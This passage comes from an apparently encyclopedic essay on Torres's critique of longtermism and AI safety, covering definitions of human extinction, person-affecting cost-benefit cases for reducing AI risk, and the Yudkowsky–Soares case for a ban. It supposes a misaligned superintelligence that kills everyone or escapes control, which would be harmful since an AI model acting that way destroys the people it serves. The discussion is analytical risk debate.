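Taken strictly, these views conflict, since the line on the graph cannot level off, jump and fall at the same point. Torres may be unsure, and writes that equivalence views "seem to be the most correct". Alternatively, Being Extinct might bring both gains and losses, which could roughly cancel out. The line would then be flat, as it is on an equivalence view, but Being Extinct would still matter morally.

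### Whether AI successors would be human

People who want to avoid "human extinction" may also disagree about what it is. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres points out that an ASI would fit this definition, so humanity in this sense would survive even if the ASI killed every member of *Homo sapiens*. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, whether biological or not. On their definition, humanity would survive only if the ASI counted as our descendant and mattered morally at least as much as we do. People who accept these definitions can still think that killing eight billion people would be horrible, but Torres says it would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone.

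*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) explains three of the six kinds of extinction that the book distinguishes. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In final extinction, it disappears without leaving any successors. In normative extinction, it has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, kills everyone to make paperclips. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would succeed us. Longtermists would still call it a catastrophe, because a successor that only makes paperclips would make it a normative extinction too.

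Longtermists therefore agree with people who care only about *Homo sapiens* that nobody should build the paperclip AI. The two groups might disagree about an AI that was conscious, happy and wise. So Torres thinks agreement on avoiding extinction may be "merely superficial", because one person may want to preserve our species while another works to replace it.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives examples of people who would welcome or accept humanity's replacement. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued that we should "engineer our extinction" so that the Earth's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects ASI to kill everyone if companies build it under conditions anything like today's, has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other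 and have fun.

Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist, even when the people who hold them say they oppose human extinction. The label fits Shiller, who thinks replacement would be an improvement, but not everyone who defines "human" broadly. A longtermist can be content for *Homo sapiens* to be replaced by its descendants one day without thinking that this would be better.

An equivalence theorist also doesn't mind our species disappearing as such. If people freely stopped having children while conscious machines took their place, and nobody suffered or died early, an equivalence theorist would not object. Torres's opposition to replacement must therefore depend on how it would happen, for instance without most people's consent, or on the further-loss views that Torres finds attractive.

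Superficial agreement can still be useful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for AI safety, acknowledges that people may come to dispute what counts as human, but suggests that they might agree more easily on avoiding extinction than on what makes AI "beneficial". That is plausible if an AI would kill everyone to make paperclips, but not if it would replace humanity with successors that some people would admire.

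### Reception

On the publisher's page for Torres's book, the astronomer Martin Rees praises its "comprehensive survey and critique" of modern thinking about extinction, and Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, calls it "admirably thorough". Publishers choose such endorsements to sell books, and neither man comments on the three families of views. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns credits Torres with recognising that the meaning of "humanity" is unclear, and finds that philosophers use the word in many ways without agreeing on one.

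Vilaça's (2026) reply to the paper on ASI, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, is much more critical. Vilaça grants that Torres's overview may be useful as an introduction but finds no clear criteria for choosing these three positions as the main ones. Vilaça also objects that Torres claims there is a gap in the literature without reviewing it properly, and reports 259 Google Scholar results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". This is weak evidence, because a work containing both phrases need not discuss why extinction would be bad.

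Having three positions also makes sense, because Being Extinct can leave matters as they are, make them worse or make them better. The scheme is less useful for distinguishing views within a family. For example, a further-loss theorist who mourns the end of music and friendship may have more in common with Torres than with one who counts 10⁵⁸ missing lives.

Vilaça's complaint about labels is stronger. Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza had argued that if extinction were imminent and irreversible, it would be better to consider creating silicon-based successors that preserved some of the value of human beings than to do nothing. Torres cited their paper as exploring a sort of "digital eugenics", a term Torres has elsewhere used for the wish to do away with biology altogether. But someone can try to save something from an unavoidable extinction without wanting it to happen.

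## Does worry about AI need the far future?

Someone who gives no weight to people who may never be born can still have a very strong reason to fear AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths. Lowering the chance to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

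Some prominent estimates are in this range. Ord's is about 10% over the next century, though he counts every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes this figure and an April 2024 remark in which Hinton put the risk above 50%. These are informed guesses, and the gap between Hinton's two figures shows how rough they are.

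The British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, although until recently he had worried more about climate change. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the extinction risk from AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a figure that includes only people alive today.

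The same calculation gives little support to very small reductions in risk. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, as in Bostrom's example, would save 80 living people in expectation. The project would be worth doing if it were cheap, but saving 80 people is no reason to put existential risk above everything else.

### Large risks and tiny reductions

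In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander advised effective altruists to talk to the public about the danger to people alive now. He cited a forecast of a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to transform society would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", a danger they can understand without first deciding what they owe to their descendants in the year 30,000.

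Alexander also values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, assuming a population of seven billion. He says that good global health charities could save that many lives for $30 million. That is about $4,300 a life. The table applies this cost per life to eight billion people and adds Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives for comparison.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Living people saved, in expectation | Cost of saving as many through charity | Lives saved if 10¹⁶ future people count |
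|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | $340 billion | 100 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $34 billion | 10 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | $34 million | 10 billion |
| A millionth of a percentage point | 80 | $340,000 | 100 million |

A donor who counts only living people should not pay $1 million for the reduction in the last row, because health charities would save about three times as many lives for the money, but a donor who also counts 10¹⁶ future people should. Both would pay far more than $1 million for the reduction in the first row.

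Alexander doubts that people often face a choice like the one in the last row, because he thinks $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million. He may be right, but he also says that we can't reliably calculate numbers that small.

He does give an example in which the two donors would disagree. We can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Someone who counts only those ten billion people has no preference. Adding Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people makes the 1% chance of preventing the war about 50,000 times as valuable as ending the poverty.

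### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley work out the case for governments in more detail. They consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one such disaster, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

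Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes research on AI safety, better detection of new pathogens and steps to prevent nuclear war. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it judges safety measures, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

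The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates their estimate more vividly but adds no evidence for it. On their other assumptions, the package would break even at about 0.06 points, so the estimate has some room for error. The AI measures might cost up to $10 billion, which a much smaller reduction, about one in 65,000, would justify.

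Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries not to develop dangerous technologies, or cut Social Security to build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not put up with this. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and claim this would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

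If worry about AI can be justified without appealing to the far future, Torres's criticism of total utilitarianism leaves most of the practical case for AI safety intact. Longtermists would still want a few extra measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

### Objections from one person at a time

These calculations all leave out the unborn, but they still add up the interests of different people. Contractualists object to that too, though they can condemn a serious risk of extinction without adding interests together.

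A principle that lets AI companies build a machine with a 10% chance of killing a farmer in Kenya gives her a very strong complaint. She owns no shares in these companies, and nobody has asked her about AI. Investors would lose money if the companies had to stop, but each investor's complaint is much weaker than hers. She can reasonably reject the principle without appealing to the danger to the other eight billion people.

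Her complaint would be far weaker if the chance were one in a hundred million. The average American faces that much risk of dying in traffic in under an hour, according to the road-death figures that Shulman and Thornley cite. So the contractualist argument also requires the danger to be fairly large.

A rights theorist might say that AI companies violate people's right not to be exposed to serious danger without their consent. The right has to be limited to serious danger, because a right against every risk would forbid driving.

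These views are better at explaining why imposing the risk would be wrong than why reducing it should come before other good causes. If numbers don't count, a 10% chance of killing everyone gives the farmer the same complaint as a 10% chance of killing only her. Most people will think the first risk is much worse, and it is difficult to say why without some adding up of harms to different people.

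### How long to wait

Leaving out future people makes a bigger difference to the question of how long to delay AI. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that catastrophic risks would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he worried that people who cared only about the present generation might try to build AI faster once they heard how powerful it could become. They might think the danger small compared with the "digital immortality of bliss" that an aligned AI could give them.

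If a safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths from disease and old age, delaying it by a year could allow up to 60 million deaths, about the number of people who now die each year. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay is worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points, which also saves 60 million lives on average. If 10¹⁶ future people count as well, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough.

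The assumption about curing nearly everything is extreme, and smaller benefits would justify a longer wait. But two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a ten-year pause because only one of them gives weight to future people. The longtermist will usually be the more cautious of the two, which is some evidence against the idea that longtermism makes people reckless with present lives.

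### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known recent argument for stopping AI does not rely on concern for future generations. It appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%, and both want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research.

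Both men also co-wrote *The Problem*, which sets out the argument in steps. Bensinger and colleagues claim that AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. They expect superintelligent AI to pursue goals, think those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and conclude that building it would be lethally dangerous. Each of these claims could be false, but none is about population ethics. The only moral premise the argument needs is that killing everyone would be terrible, which Torres accepts.

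Warnings in the autumn of 2026 were similar. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) quotes a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had resigned and said that "we could all die in the immediate future".

In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), a review of the book for Truthdig, Torres objects that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out what they hope for. Torres quotes a 2024 MIRI report which states that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Torres reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting to stop AI now so that a controllable superintelligence can later lead to a posthuman civilisation with no lasting place for *Homo sapiens*.

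It is reasonable to tell readers this, since they might otherwise think the two men would always oppose superintelligence. But it doesn't weaken their argument that building it now would kill everyone.

A useful survey would ask people in AI safety whether they would stay in the field if they adopted a person-affecting view and stopped counting future lives. Finding that most of them are utilitarians would not answer this, since people who like quantitative ethics may also be the most likely to come across arguments about AI. Individual testimony is mixed. One commenter under Alexander's post thought that longtermism makes little difference to anyone who already accepts the arguments about AI risk, while MacAskill preferred to promote longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

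Some people with no known commitment to longtermism also believe in the danger. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher can give such an estimate without any view about future generations. The figure is shaky, though, because answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

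### Where the field came from

Torres's case is stronger on history. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can) to the movements they call TESCREAL. Besides transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, these include extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon.

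In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) briefly recounts how the safety field began. Transhumanists around the turn of the century believed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let humans become posthuman, but realised the same technologies might destroy the world. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole areas of research. Bostrom and Yudkowsky rejected this because without the technologies there would be no posthuman future. They came to see superintelligence as both the best route to that future and the greatest threat to it, and Yudkowsky set out to make superintelligence safe.

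Other accounts support parts of this story. Transformer's *Book Review* describes how Yudkowsky first tried to build artificial general intelligence, then turned to safety after realising it might be deadly. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025), he helped introduce the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first funder, and Sam Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. An interviewee on the podcast The Last Invention traces today's talk of superintelligence and its risks to the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1980s. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres also writes from experience, having been a member of the movement from 2009 to 2019.

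People feared intelligent machines long before anyone called themselves an Extropian or a longtermist. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Torres's history is therefore a better account of how AI safety became an organised field than of how the fear began.

The field's history also can't show that the fear of AI is mistaken. Astronomers inherited centuries of observations from astrologers, and this doesn't make their predictions of eclipses any less accurate. But the history gives us a reason to check the field's assumptions. People who hope that superintelligence will bring paradise may be too ready to believe that it is coming soon, and they may stop objecting to it once they think it is safe.

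Besides the historical argument, Torres makes one from definitions. If an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents a posthuman utopia, then an "aligned" AI, one that avoids such a catastrophe, must bring the utopia about. Torres concludes that the aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" are broadly pro-extinctionist. This conclusion depends on Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley describe alignment research as work to make sure that very powerful AI systems "do what we intend", and people can intend many things that have nothing to do with posthumans.

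In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan grants that the people grouped under the acronym share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will determine the future and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

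Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres has since said that an effective altruist who works only on poverty or animal welfare would not count as part of the movement. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address people who work on AI safety and reject the other ideas.

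Brennan also says that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and that nobody has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill us in 30 years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is right about large, near risks, but philosophy does matter when the reductions in risk are tiny or when safety requires a long delay.

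### Torres's doubts and the case for a ban

Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the facts less than the tone of the Truthdig review suggests. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, much as people destroy ant colonies when they build a road. But in 2025 Torres did not think we were "anywhere close" to building one.

In the paper on ASI from the same year, Torres is "quite skeptical" of AI doomers and dismisses one widely read scenario of AI catastrophe as mostly science fiction. Torres points out that adding details makes a story feel more believable while making it less likely to be true. That is a good reason to distrust any particular scenario, but a weaker reason to doubt the overall danger, because disaster by some path is at least as likely as disaster by any one path.

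Torres's doubts about timing do not remove the reason to worry either. Suppose someone gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving in the next few decades and thinks it would then be 90% likely to kill everyone. The risk is 4.5%, or 360 million expected deaths. To make the danger negligible while keeping the 90% figure, Torres would need to be nearly certain that superintelligence will not arrive in that period. AI has also advanced a great deal since Torres wrote the review.

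Torres is more pessimistic about control than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle". Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a system that keeps rewriting itself safely forever to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is too strong, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion and nobody has found a similar law about AI. But the worry behind it is real, since even a 1% chance of control failing each year would add up to about a 63% chance within a century. Yudkowsky and Soares would need that yearly risk to keep falling.

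Torres therefore calls for a permanent ban on attempts to build ASI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would allow them once people knew how to build it safely. In the 2026 essay on AI safety, Torres describes a ban on such dangerous technologies as "the most obvious option". Torres can defend this position without appealing to future people. If nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, waiting will not produce a safe version that could cure the sick, so there is no benefit to weigh against the danger.

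Brennan asks how Torres would enforce such a moratorium. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even if they had nuclear weapons. Brennan doesn't see how a ban could work without some threat of force. The problem is worse for Torres than for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a permanent ban would have to hold under every future government, even as computers became much cheaper.
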